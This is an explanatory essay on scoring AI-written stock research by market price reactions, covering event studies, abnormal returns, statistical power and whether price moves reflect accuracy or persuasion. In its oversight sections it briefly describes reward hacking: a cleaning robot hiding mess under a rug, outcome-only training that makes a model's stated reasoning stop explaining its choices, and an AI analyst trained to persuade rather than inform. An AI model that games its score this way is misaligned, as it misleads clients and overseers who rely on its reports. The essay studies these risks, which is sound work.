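# Using Market Reactions to Score the Quality of AI-Generated Analysis

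## What it means to grade an AI analyst by the market

An AI analyst is a system built on a language model that produces financial analysis, such as company reports, earnings forecasts, ratings and news summaries. These systems write analyses faster than experts can check them. One proposed remedy is to grade each analysis by how prices move after it appears or by whether professional investors adopt it. Finance researchers already have methods for this, having measured for decades how share prices respond to human analysts. It is less clear whether these methods give trustworthy grades when an AI system publishes thousands of analyses.

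In July 2025, for example, the Japanese online broker Rakuten Securities gave its more than 12 million customers free access to StockWise, a product of the AI company BridgeWise. BridgeWise (2025) said at the launch that StockWise gives each stock a rating of its expected performance over the next three to six months, a target price, a comparison with the rest of its industry and a breakdown of how the price moved after the latest earnings. StockWise updates all of these as companies disclose new information. *Rakuten Securities Clients Generated 3 Million AI Stock Reports in 24 Hours* (Chmiel, 2025) puts the coverage at more than 7,100 stocks. The three million figure is ambiguous, because Chmiel also describes it as report views, and BridgeWise's co-founder Dor Eligula wrote that users "engaged with" the reports. It works out to about 420 per stock, so most were presumably repeat views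 of the same few thousand analyses.

A few thousand is still too many to check by hand. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorgan study of AI-written stock research, found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one report. At twenty hours each, grading 7,100 stocks once would take about seventy people a full year. A StockWise page is probably much shorter than those reports, but even at an hour each, grading them all would take three or four people a full year, and the pages change whenever a company files results.

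The obvious shortcut is to have a second AI system grade the report. Haque and colleagues tried three AI judges, whose agreement with human graders on pairs of reports ranged from 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 percent for GPT-5. In *AI Analyst*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade AI-written commentary on stock indices, and its scores had correlations with human scores of only 0.22 to 0.57, depending on the criterion. Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better. But a judge who rereads the report with the same facts has no new evidence about whether the forecast will come true, while the next day's share price might provide some.

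### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means judging AI work reliably even when there is too much of it, or it is too hard, for people to check directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the owner would grade the robot after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can do well on that check by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper suggests combining a few long inspections with many quick checks, and learning when the quick checks are reliable.

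That example is about a shortage of time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were more concerned with how people who lack the skill to match a system at a task can still give it reliable labels, reward signals or critiques. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of the work as the two practical sources of the problem. Financial analysis has both problems. Nobody at a broker can read every report, and even an expert who spends a week on one cannot yet tell whether its target price is right.

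Most of the methods under study address the difficulty of judging AI output. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI helpers to supervise AI systems, and supervise the helpers in the same way. (Bowman and colleagues also list a technique called market making, in which a model produces arguments meant to shift a judge's belief as far as possible. It involves no financial market.) *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank such methods for systems in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using these protocols in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which is the half of the problem that a market score would address.

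Finance looks like a good place to try grading AI analysis by later events. Bowman and colleagues propose testing oversight methods by letting non-experts supervise an AI system and having experts grade the result only at the end. Forecasts can be graded against later events instead. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) argue that, in general, the passage of time is enough to label forecasts. Few fields get these labels as often as finance, where prices are public and change every trading day. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have similarly argued that AI systems could learn from signals in the world, and TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* gives profit as one of their examples.

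Mistakes in finance also cost the reader money, which gives professional investors a motive to judge carefully that hired annotators lack. Li Jianfeng's Securities Times commentary *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (2026) (roughly, "AI is an assistant, not a stand-in") describes Chinese brokers' AI-assisted reports, which human analysts sign after working with AI tools. The reports it describes reached the market with policy information and industry data that the tools had invented. China's securities association responded by forbidding analysts to rely on unverified AI output, but there is still a shortage of people to check it.

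### Who writes investment research and who reads it

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and write reports for those firms' clients. Buy-side investors work for the clients, which are pension funds, mutual funds, hedge funds and others that manage money and decide what to trade. Vendors such as BridgeWise belong to neither side, and their readers are often private individuals. Seeking Alpha's *Combining the power of AI with human expertise to transform stock analysis* (2024) announced one-click AI reports on more than 3,000 US-traded stocks for amateurs and professionals, with a notice that the company could not guarantee their accuracy.

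Most of a research report is argument, but three parts are definite enough to score. The rating is the analyst's advice to clients to buy, hold or sell. The target price is where the analyst expects the share to trade, usually within six to twelve months. The earnings forecast is the analyst's prediction of the company's results, most often as earnings per share, for coming quarters or years.

### Four signals that are easy to confuse

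Suppose an AI analyst publishes a report on a stock that trades at $100. It rates the stock a buy, sets a price target of $120, and forecasts earnings of $2.40 a share, while other analysts expect $2.20. Letting the market grade this report could mean any of four things.

The quickest measure is the immediate price response, which arrives within minutes or days. Researchers usually express it as an abnormal return, the share's return minus the return predicted from market movements and other known factors. If the abnormal return is one percent, traders apparently learned something they thought worth acting on. The response measures what traders considered news at the time, so a correct report that tells them nothing new scores zero, while a surprising false report can score high until someone catches the error. The measure also requires a specific release time and readers who trade. StockWise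 has such readers, but it updates continuously and customers open it whenever they like, so it would be hard to tell which price move to count.

The return over later weeks or months is the natural test of a rating or a target price, because a client who bought at $100 wants to know where the share stands after three, six or twelve months. But by then interest rates, competitors and lawsuits have also moved the price. Haque and colleagues scored ratings from four AI research agents and one professional firm by whether the share later moved in the direction the report advised. The ranking depended heavily on when they measured. OpenAI's agent came fourth of the five at three months, with 63 percent of its calls right, and first at six months, with 77 percent. The study had at most fifty reports from each source, and in a sample that size chance alone typically moves such a percentage by six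 or seven points, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which source gives better advice.

The realised fundamental is the figure the company eventually reports. If earnings come in at $2.38, the forecast of $2.40 was good whatever the share price did. The figure takes from a few weeks, for the next quarterly results, to three years, for the longest forecasts, to arrive. This signal is the least exposed to traders' mood, but it is also the narrowest, because a perfect earnings forecast doesn't help an investor if the price already reflected it. In the same JPMorgan study, the professional firm's revenue forecasts missed by about 11 percent on average and the AI agents' by 19 to 25 percent. But the firm had the worst record of the five on the direction of the share price at six months, so a score based on fundamentals would have ranked a different analyst first than a score based on returns.

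Adoption by professional users is evidence from what informed people choose, keep, pay for or act on. Some of this evidence is available immediately, such as who opens a report. More informative evidence, such as whether a fund renews its subscription, takes a year or so. Adoption could in principle reflect qualities that prices don't capture, such as a clear account of the risks, but it also reflects convenience, low fees and good marketing. The Rakuten figures show that use can be a poor measure of quality. On the first day, no customer could know whether the ratings were any good, because even the shortest-term ratings covered three months. BridgeWise's *Rakuten Securities’ Growth Engine* (2026) gives a later figure of 1.2 billion yen in new revenue over five months, but this is the broker's income and does not show whether customers who followed the ratings made money. Most of those customers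 are also not professionals.

### Outcomes and reasoning

Each of these signals grades an analysis by what happens after it appears. AI researchers call this outcome-based supervision, as opposed to process-based supervision, which grades the steps of the work. For an AI analyst, a process score would grade the evidence and reasoning in a report, regardless of how the price later moved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes outcome rewards as easy to collect but sparse, since they do not show which step went wrong. It describes process rewards as richer but harder to collect, and easier to exploit if badly specified. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares the two on school mathematics and recommends outcome-based supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based supervision otherwise.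 A share price is probably not a complete measure of an analysis's success.

Grading only outcomes can also make the reasoning worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained a small language model to choose chess moves, where an engine can check every claim in the model's analysis. Rewarding only the final move raised the share of best moves from 21 to 53 percent, but the share of positions in which the model played the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 96 to 72 percent. When the researchers also rewarded correct intermediate claims, accuracy was about the same, at 54 percent, and the model followed its own analysis in 98 percent of positions. The worry for finance is that an AI analyst's ratings could improve while the written reasons its clients read no longer explain those ratings.

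That outcome is not inevitable. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned from postmortems of corporate takeovers. Its forecasts improved, and an AI grader found that 0.1 percent of the claims in its reports lacked support, down from 0.3 percent before training. That check is weaker than the one in chess, though, because a report can pass it even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its claims.

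### Scoring a model and training on the score

An evaluator uses a score to measure how good an AI analyst is, while a trainer adjusts the model to raise that score. A score that works well for evaluation can work badly for training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that has nothing to do with good analysis (reward hacking).

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about world events, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and tested it on questions from February 2025 onwards. All the training events resolved after the original model's knowledge ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. For a forecast probability *p*, the reward was log *p* if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent therefore scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. This is a proper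 scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the model's squared error by 27 percent.

A price response lacks two features of that design. First, no theorem guarantees that an analyst gets the largest price response by reporting an honest view, and exaggerating may well produce a larger one. Second, the outcomes in *Future-as-Label* came from a separate system that was not given the model's forecasts, whereas a price response comes from traders who have read the report. A forecast of next quarter's earnings is much closer to the Metaculus case, because a company's earnings do not normally depend on what an outside analyst writes.

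Evaluation can also turn into a kind of training more easily than it seems. If a firm tries fifty versions of its AI analyst and keeps the one with the best returns, it has not trained a model in the technical sense, but it has selected for high scores, whether they came from skill or luck.

### What the evidence has to show

Market scores can work as oversight only if better analyses score higher, as judged by an independent standard such as forecast accuracy or expert inspection of the reasoning. The few expensive inspections that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommended would establish whether this holds, which a study cannot do by reporting only that prices moved.

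The signal also has to be precise enough to use. Suppose a typical share moves two percent on an ordinary day and a good report moves it by 0.2 percent. Distinguishing that effect from zero takes around 400 independent reports. Distinguishing two AI analysts whose average effects differ by 0.05 percentage points takes about 12,000 reports from each. An AI analyst can produce that many, but reports released on the same day share the same market shocks, so thousands of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent reports.

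A market-based score also has to remain accurate when people optimise for it. A score that ranks today's systems correctly may stop doing so once developers train on it, vendors advertise it, or an AI analyst has enough readers to move the price used to grade its work.

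## How an event study turns a price move into a score

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price. The method dates back to at least 1933. That year, according to *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), James Dolley counted how many share prices rose and how many fell around 95 stock splits. Modern versions instead test whether abnormal returns are larger than chance would produce.

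### From a price to an abnormal return

The researcher first dates the event, here the public release of an analysis, and chooses an event window around it. MacKinlay describes the usual window as the release day plus at least the next day, because news released after the market closes only affects prices the following morning. Studies of analysts often add the day before, which makes the window three days long.

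Next comes an estimate of the share's normal return, from an estimation window that ends before the event window starts. MacKinlay uses 250 trading days in one example and mentions 120 in another. The standard choice is the market model, a straight line fitted to the share's daily returns and the market's:

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ Rₘₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Rᵢₜ is the return of share *i* on day *t*, Rₘₜ is the market's return that day, βᵢ is how strongly the share follows the market, αᵢ is its average return when the market is flat, and εᵢₜ is everything else. The estimation window has to exclude the event, or the event would affect the benchmark used to measure it. This is easy when an analyst writes about a company four times a year, but an AI analyst that reports on every company each week leaves no 120-day stretch free of its own reports. The benchmark then includes some of the effect of earlier reports,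 which probably does little harm if each one moves the price only slightly.

Subtracting the fitted return gives the abnormal return, and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum over the event window:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢ Rₘₜ)

CARᵢ = the sum of ARᵢₜ over the days in the window

Suppose an AI analyst publishes a buy rating on a share with a β of 1.25 and an α of zero.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
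|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | +0.4% | +0.5% | +0.3% | −0.2% |
| Release | +0.8% | +1.0% | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| After release | −0.4% | −0.5% | −0.2% | +0.3% |

The share gained 1.6 percent over the three days, but the market accounts for 1.0 percentage points of that, so the CAR is 0.6 percent. To score buy and sell ratings together, one can flip the sign for the sells, so that a positive score always means the price moved in the direction the rating implied.

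A single CAR says very little, so researchers average over *N* reports and divide by the standard error:

t = (average CAR) / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single CAR. A value beyond about ±1.96 would occur by chance only 5 percent of the time if the reports had no effect.

MacKinlay's example covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index. When earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5 percent, the average abnormal return on the announcement day was 0.965 percent. The standard error was 0.104, so the test statistic was above nine. When earnings missed by more than 2.5 percent, the average was −0.679 percent, and announcements close to the forecast had no detectable effect. The companies with good news also had an average abnormal return of 1.0 percent over the previous twenty days, so about half of the response came before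 the announcement.

The choice of model for the normal return matters less than one might expect. Brown and Warner (1985), in *Using Daily Stock Returns*, drew 250 samples of 50 American shares, gave each share a random date in place of a real event, and checked how often the test reported an effect. With the market model, it did so in 4.4 percent of samples, close to the intended false-positive rate of 5 percent. When they added an artificial return of 1 percent on the event day, the test with the market model detected it in 80 percent of samples. The test still detected the return in 76 percent of samples when they subtracted only each share's own average return and ignored the market. The market model explained only about a tenth of the daily variation in a typical share's return, so removing the market's part left most of the noise.

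Factor models extend the line with further returns, such as those of small companies relative to large ones, or those of the share's industry:

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ Rₘₜ + γᵢ Fₜ + … + εᵢₜ

MacKinlay finds that the extra factors usually add little. They add more when the companies in the sample all come from one industry or size group, as they would for an AI analyst that covers only banks or only small technology companies.

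### Trading volume and shorter windows

EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* also describes studies of whether an event changed trading activity or the spread of returns. A simple measure of abnormal volume is the logarithm of the day's trading volume minus its average over the estimation window. It can detect a report that many people traded on even if buying and selling balanced out and the price didn't move. But volume has no direction, so it can't show whether a buy rating was good advice, and a misleading report that provokes disagreement could score higher than a sound one.

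A shorter window cuts the noise. MacKinlay calculates that, with 50 companies and a true effect of 1 percent, a test detects the effect 94 percent of the time with daily returns, 35 percent with weekly returns and 12 percent with monthly returns. A window shorter than a day should cut the noise further. If a share's daily standard deviation is 2 percent and the movement spreads evenly over six and a half hours of trading, the standard deviation over thirty minutes is about 0.55 percent.

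MacKinlay, writing when data on individual trades had only recently become common, was unsure whether windows shorter than a day were worth the complications. One complication is that recorded prices bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. A thirty-minute window also requires an open market and a release time accurate to within minutes. It misses trades by clients who take a day to read the report, as well as any later price reversal.

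### How many reports a score needs

With a daily standard deviation of 2 percent and no correlation between days, a three-day CAR has a standard deviation of 2% × √3, or about 3.5 percent. Suppose an AI analyst's reports move prices by 0.3 percent on average in the direction they advise. The number of independent reports needed to detect this is

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

where δ is the true average response, 1.96 is the threshold for the test and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80 percent chance of passing it. With σ at 3.46 percent and δ at 0.3 percent, *N* is about 1,050.

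Comparing two analysts is much harder because the difference between their effects is usually smaller than either effect. Both averages also contribute noise, which doubles the number of reports needed from each. If their true average responses differ by 0.1 points, it takes about 19,000 independent reports from each analyst to tell them apart.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Accepting an even chance of finding the effect halves the number of reports needed. A one-day window needs a third as many, and a thirty-minute window would reduce the 1,050 to about 27 if the whole response arrived within half an hour. The average share in Brown and Warner's data had a daily standard deviation of 2.53 percent after removing the market, which raises the 1,050 to nearly 1,700. Long windows make an effect especially hard to detect. When Brown and Warner placed their artificial 1 percent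 somewhere in an eleven-day window, the test found it in only 13 percent of samples.

The test is also less likely to detect an effect when shares are more volatile. In samples of 20 shares, it detected a 1 percent effect 64 percent of the time on the New York Stock Exchange but 29 percent of the time on the American Stock Exchange, whose shares were more volatile. An AI analyst that covers large companies with stable share prices will therefore show reliably good results sooner than an equally skilled one that covers small companies. Dividing each abnormal return by that share's standard deviation stops the most volatile shares from dominating the average, but it doesn't make their returns more informative.

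News can also make a share more volatile without moving its price up or down on average, and a test that estimates σ from quiet days will find effects that aren't there. Brown and Warner doubled the variance on the event day and got false positives in 12 percent of samples instead of 4.4 percent. Estimating σ from the spread of the event-day returns brought the rate back to 4 percent.

### Reports that share a day or a sector

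All of these counts assume that the reports are independent. If a new tariff hits chipmakers on the day an AI analyst reports on fifty of them, all fifty CARs contain the same shock. Subtracting the market's return removes only the part that chipmakers share with everyone else. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, show how much the remaining correlation matters. If *n* abnormal returns each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

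(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the penalty for dependence, which can be large even when correlations are small. After the market's part is removed, the daily returns of companies in the same industry have an average correlation of about 0.04. At a correlation of 0.05, the penalty for 100 companies is nearly six, and a standard test that ignores it gives a false positive more than 40 percent of the time.

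A set of n reports with correlation ρ contains as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.04, a thousand same-day reports on one industry contain about as much information as 24 independent ones, and a million contain about as much as 25. An AI analyst that published fifty such reports at a time would need 62 release days with no overlapping windows, or about 3,100 reports, to match 1,050 independent ones.

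Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, correct the test by dividing the t-statistic by the square root of the penalty, which they calculate from the average correlation in the estimation window. If the test estimates σ from event-day returns, it needs a further adjustment, because shared shocks move those returns together and their spread then understates σ. An older solution combines the stocks from one day's reports into a portfolio and treats its return as a single observation. This needs no estimate of the correlations, but Kolari and Pynnönen find that it is less likely to detect real effects. Researchers can also cluster standard errors by date, which allows any pattern of correlation among reports from the same day.

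The problem is smaller when the companies are spread over many industries. When Brown and Warner gave all 50 randomly chosen shares the same event date, a test that ignored both the market and the correlation gave false positives in 25 percent of samples. Using the market model reduced this to 8 percent. A mixture of ratings also helps. If an AI analyst rates half the chipmakers a buy and half a sell, the tariff raises some scores and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out.

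None of these corrections helps distinguish between two AI analysts that publish a buy rating on the same share in the same hour. Both get the same CAR, regardless of which one moved the price or how much their reasoning differs. Their scores can differ only when they cover different shares, publish at different times or give different ratings.

### Portfolios and years

When event windows last for months, they overlap so much that it makes little sense to count each report as a separate observation. Researchers usually build a portfolio instead, buying the shares an analyst rates highly, selling short those it rates poorly, and updating the holdings as the ratings change. Each month's portfolio return then counts as one observation, which already reflects the correlation between shares.

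The usual measure of such a portfolio is the Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its return. The average grows more precise with the square root of time, so after *T* years the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times √T. Turned around, this gives the number of years needed for a t-statistic of 2:

years = (2 / annual Sharpe ratio)²

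A portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes four years to reach the threshold. With a ratio of 0.5, which would be respectable for a real fund, it has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold after 16 years. An 80 percent chance takes about 31 years.

Ranking two analysts in this way usually takes too long to be practical. Suppose their portfolios have annual Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.7, are equally volatile and move independently. The difference between their returns has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.14, so it would take 200 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Even if the portfolios had a correlation of 0.8, it would take 40 years. No AI model will stay in use for that long, so despite its problems, the short event window is the only version of the price signal that could grade a model before it is replaced.

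### What event studies found about human analysts

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major American brokers. Prices moved sharply when the recommendations came out, although few of them coincided with new public news or contained previously unavailable facts. Prices then kept moving in the same direction, rising a further 2.4 percent on average after buy recommendations and falling another 9.1 percent over six months after sell recommendations. If that pattern still holds, a three-day window would greatly understate the value of a good sell recommendation. It may not, because Gocek (2016), in *Can Analysts Pick Stocks for the Long-Run?*, summarises a later study that found the drift after recommendation changes indistinguishable from zero between 2003 and 2010.

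The initial response is more controversial than the drift. Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, concluded that analysts mostly follow recent news, downgrading after bad news and upgrading after good, and that the average price reaction to the revisions themselves is too small to matter. Suppose a company reports poor earnings on Monday evening, its shares open 8 percent lower on Tuesday, and an analyst downgrades it at 11 a.m. The three-day CAR around the downgrade is about −8 percent, but the whole move came before the downgrade. More data doesn't remove this confounding, because the news and the downgrade arrive together every time.

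According to *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, dozens of studies have replicated Womack's three-day result, while the studies that find no such effect use returns within the trading day. Shorter windows can separate the reaction to a downgrade from the reaction to earnings news, but they could also mislead if release times are recorded late, a problem the paper investigates. If clients receive a downgrade at ten and the database records it at noon, a short window around noon misses the response and can make an informative analyst seem to be repeating old news.

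K. Ramesh and colleagues also disputed the piggybacking account in a 2015 study. According to Rice Business, only 28 percent of revisions agreed with the company news they followed, and the rest were independent of it or went against it. Rice Business adds that this makes the revisions new but not necessarily correct.

I don't think either side's evidence settles how much human analysts add, and the question is harder for AI analysts. A system that publishes within minutes of a company filing releases nearly all its reports when it is hardest to tell the report's effect from the filing's.

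 Researchers can leave out reports that appear close to company news, or include the news in the statistical model as a control.

Loh and Stulz (2011), in *When Are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, pointed out that an average response can be significant even if no single recommendation visibly moves a price. They found that only 12 percent of recommendation changes visibly moved one. An earlier version, Loh and Stulz (2009), used a sample that avoids confounding news as far as possible. More than a third of the price reactions in that sample went the wrong way, with the stock rising after a downgrade or falling after an upgrade. Both findings concern recommendation changes, which are the most newsworthy thing an analyst publishes.

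### How much of the response a report's content explains

Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, measures the connection between reports and prices differently, by asking how well the content of a report accounts for the CAR around it. The sample has 122,252 reports on the companies in the S&P 100 index, without those released on the day of an earnings announcement. A language model turned the text of each report into 5,120 numbers. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that discourages large coefficients, then learned from earlier years how those numbers went with three-day CARs, and Lv tested it on reports from 2015 to 2023. The score is the out-of-sample R²:

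R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared CARs)

A model that always predicts zero scores 0 percent, and a perfect one scores 100 percent. The analysts' numerical revisions (to recommendations, earnings forecasts and target prices) scored 9.01 percent, the text scored 10.19 percent, and the two together scored 12.28 percent. The difference between the text and the numerical revisions is not statistically significant at conventional levels, but the gain from combining them is. The combined score was 22.63 percent for reports that changed a recommendation, while reports that only repeated earlier earnings forecasts had no detectable explanatory power.

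Lv also checked whether the reports only repeat what managers say on earnings calls. Among reports released the day after an announcement, the call transcripts alone explained 4.20 percent of the variation in returns, the reports 9.72 percent and the two together 11.96 percent. Lv takes this as refuting the idea that analysts merely restate earnings information. That seems too strong, because the three-day window opens the day before the report. An analyst who writes "the shares fell sharply on weak guidance" is describing part of the return that the model is meant to explain, and a call transcript can't contain that sentence. The R² for the text is lower in Lv's other windows, between 6.92 and 7.57 percent. Two of those windows start on the release day, but even those include any price moves that morning before the report came out.

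### What the remainder means for one report

Even if the 12.28 percent comes entirely from the reports, almost 88 percent of the variation remains unexplained. Some of that could come from content the model failed to extract, but most of it presumably comes from other news and ordinary trading. With a three-day standard deviation of 3.5 percent, everything the model extracts from a report reduces the uncertainty about the CAR only to about 3.2 percent.

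The same figure can be used to estimate how much credit a report should get for a price move. If a share rises by an abnormal 5 percent around a report, the best linear estimate of the part associated with the report's content is 12.28 percent of that, or about 0.6 percentage points. If one report truly moves its share by 0.6 percent and another by 0.3 percent, the first gets the higher CAR only about 52 percent of the time, so a grader who used the CAR to choose between them would do little better than chance.

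Averaging over enough reports overcomes the noise in individual price moves, but few human analysts write enough of them. The 1,305 analysts in Lv's sample have about 94 reports each, and detecting a response of 0.3 percent takes 1,050, so the method can usually grade them only as a group. An AI analyst can easily write 1,050 reports, but they must be spread over enough days and industries for the averaging to work.

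The R² shows that certain kinds of content tend to go with certain price moves, but it doesn't measure quality. A careful downgrade and a careless one with the same message could get much the same predicted return.

The length of the return window affects which content gets credit. In the three-day data, the analysis of the income statement accounts for 67 percent of the text's explanatory power. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) applies a similar method to 1.2 million reports and returns over the following twelve months. Passages on strategy and long-term outlook make up 15 percent of the text but contribute 41 percent of the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio built on the predictions, compared with 16 percent for financial analysis. That portfolio earned 1.04 percent a month between 2005 and 2023, or 0.68 percent after adjusting for standard factors, with a t-statistic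 of 2.64. A grader using only the first three days of returns would give little credit to the passages most useful to a long-term investor.

Two drafts of the paper explain these returns differently. The predictions worked best for reports that came with bad news but described good long-term prospects. Lv's March 2025 draft attributes this to the market overreacting to the bad news, which would mean the immediate price response was partly a mistake that was reversed in later months. The July draft reports the same headline returns but attributes them to valuable information that spreads into prices slowly, which would mean the immediate response was incomplete.

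## What theory says a price response can reveal

The size of the first price move shows how much a report surprised traders and how far it persuaded them. It doesn't show how much the report was worth, because traders can at first give a report too much weight or too little. Lv's two drafts differ on which mistake traders made.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Suppose a report argues that a share is worth s percent more than its current price. Someone who could judge the evidence perfectly would accept a fraction k* of that claim, while traders accept a fraction k. The price moves at once by

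k × s

If traders later find out what the evidence was worth, the price moves again, on average by

(k* − k) × s

The price later drifts further in the same direction if k is below k*, and part of the first move reverses if k is above k*. The first and later moves add up to k* × s, which doesn't depend on how traders first read the report.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, take two reports that make equally large claims:

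| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (s) | 4% | 4% |
| Weight it deserves (k*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight traders give it (k) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Immediate move | +0.4% | +1.6% |
| Later move | +1.6% | −0.8% |
| Total | +2.0% | +0.8% |

The immediate score ranks B first, and the final score ranks A first.

A grader could wait for the later move, but waiting adds a lot of noise. Suppose the drift or reversal takes sixty trading days and the shares' daily returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent. The grader would then need about 2,600 independent reports of each kind to show that reports like A are worth more than reports like B. It takes only about 44 of each kind to show that reports like B get the bigger first-day response, so a grader who stops after the first day would soon be confident of the wrong ranking.

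People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that this happens because people usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat most news as if it had middling strength. In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. They treated the card as about twice as strong a clue as it was when the decks were nearly alike, and reacted too little when the decks were very different. On the curve fitted to a follow-up experiment, a card that should raise a probability from 50 to 90 percent raises it to only about 81 percent.

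The researchers also asked 500 basketball fans how each shot changed a team's chance of winning. The fans gave first-quarter shots, which are weak predictors of the result, about 1.6 times the right weight, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the right weight. If traders misjudged reports A and B by the same factors, both reports would move the price by about 1.3 percent, even though A is worth two and a half times as much as B.

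The same pattern appears in market prices. Nobody can observe the correct reaction to each piece of market news, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property of rational beliefs. If p is the probability of an event, the squared changes in p should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. A probability that goes from 50 to 60 percent and back has moved without reducing uncertainty, and if that happens often, people are overreacting. In about twenty years of S&P 500 option prices, the implied probabilities moved too much when the options were months from expiry and daily news was weak evidence about the outcome. In the last two weeks before expiry, they moved by the right amount or too little.

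None of this concerns analyst reports directly. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals, and company analysis fits that description. The weight k probably also depends on things other than evidence, such as who wrote the report and how confident it sounds. If traders distrust AI analysts in general, even an excellent report will get a small response. A developer could also raise k without changing k* by training a model to write more persuasively.

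### Good analysis that moves no price

Some useful analysis produces no price response. If an AI analyst studies a company carefully and correctly concludes that its shares are fairly priced, s and the price move are both zero, as they are when a report makes a correct point that traders already know. A client may still value the independent check, but a grader who looked only at price responses would score either report as if it contained no analysis.

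Warnings about unlikely events are harder to score. Suppose a report correctly finds that a company has a 10 percent chance of losing a lawsuit and that losing would cut its value by 30 percent. If traders ignore the warning, the price doesn't move, and nine times out of ten the company wins, so the warning looks pointless. If traders believe it, the price falls by 3 percent and, nine times out of ten, recovers when the company wins, just as it would if the report had been mistaken. An average over many such warnings would be fair, but because the events are rare, it takes a great many to make that average reliable.

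Private use also hides good analysis. A fund that acts on an unpublished report moves the price gradually as it trades, and there is no release date to measure from. If the report persuades the fund not to buy, there is no trade at all. Funds have a reason to keep their best analysis private, so published reports may be a poor sample of what an AI analyst can do.

### The case for trusting prices

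Friedrich Hayek gave a good reason to take prices seriously when he argued in 1945 that they bring together knowledge scattered among many people, none of whom has all of it. One trader may know that a supplier's orders have dropped, and another that a rival is about to cut prices. Both facts can affect how the share price responds to a report.

Traders with money at stake can also correct each other's mistakes. If report B pushes a share up by 1.6 percent when the share should have risen by 0.8 percent, a trader who sees the mistake can sell short and profit from the reversal. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) quotes Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, making a similar argument about banks. Stern pointed out that market prices come almost continuously from a very large number of people with funds at risk, and that they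 cost supervisors almost nothing. Someone overseeing thousands of AI reports would want assessments with the same properties.

Prices have done well as forecasts, too. Bond and colleagues mention a 1984 study by Roll, which suggested that orange juice futures predicted the weather better than the US National Weather Service. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites more recent work by Diercks and colleagues, who found that prices on the prediction market Kalshi were at least as accurate as professional forecasts of US inflation and GDP. A few informed traders may be enough to make prices accurate. Galanis describes another study of prediction markets in which informed traders were a small minority, but the markets that had them forecast better.

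Prices seem to reflect public information more fully than private information. Page and Siemroth examined 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. This is encouraging for market scores, since a published report is public. But the information in such experiments is usually much easier to interpret than a long report on a company.

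If AI systems do more of the trading, their trades will account for more of the price response used to score an analysis. Galanis ran 1,772 prediction markets in which three AI traders each held part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. In the two easier designs, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. In a harder design it gave 0.73, and in the hardest 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The hardest design required traders to reason through more than two levels of what others knew about each other's knowledge. In April 2026, more capable models did better in every design except the hardest, where they made fewer confident mistakes but more often left the price near 0.5.

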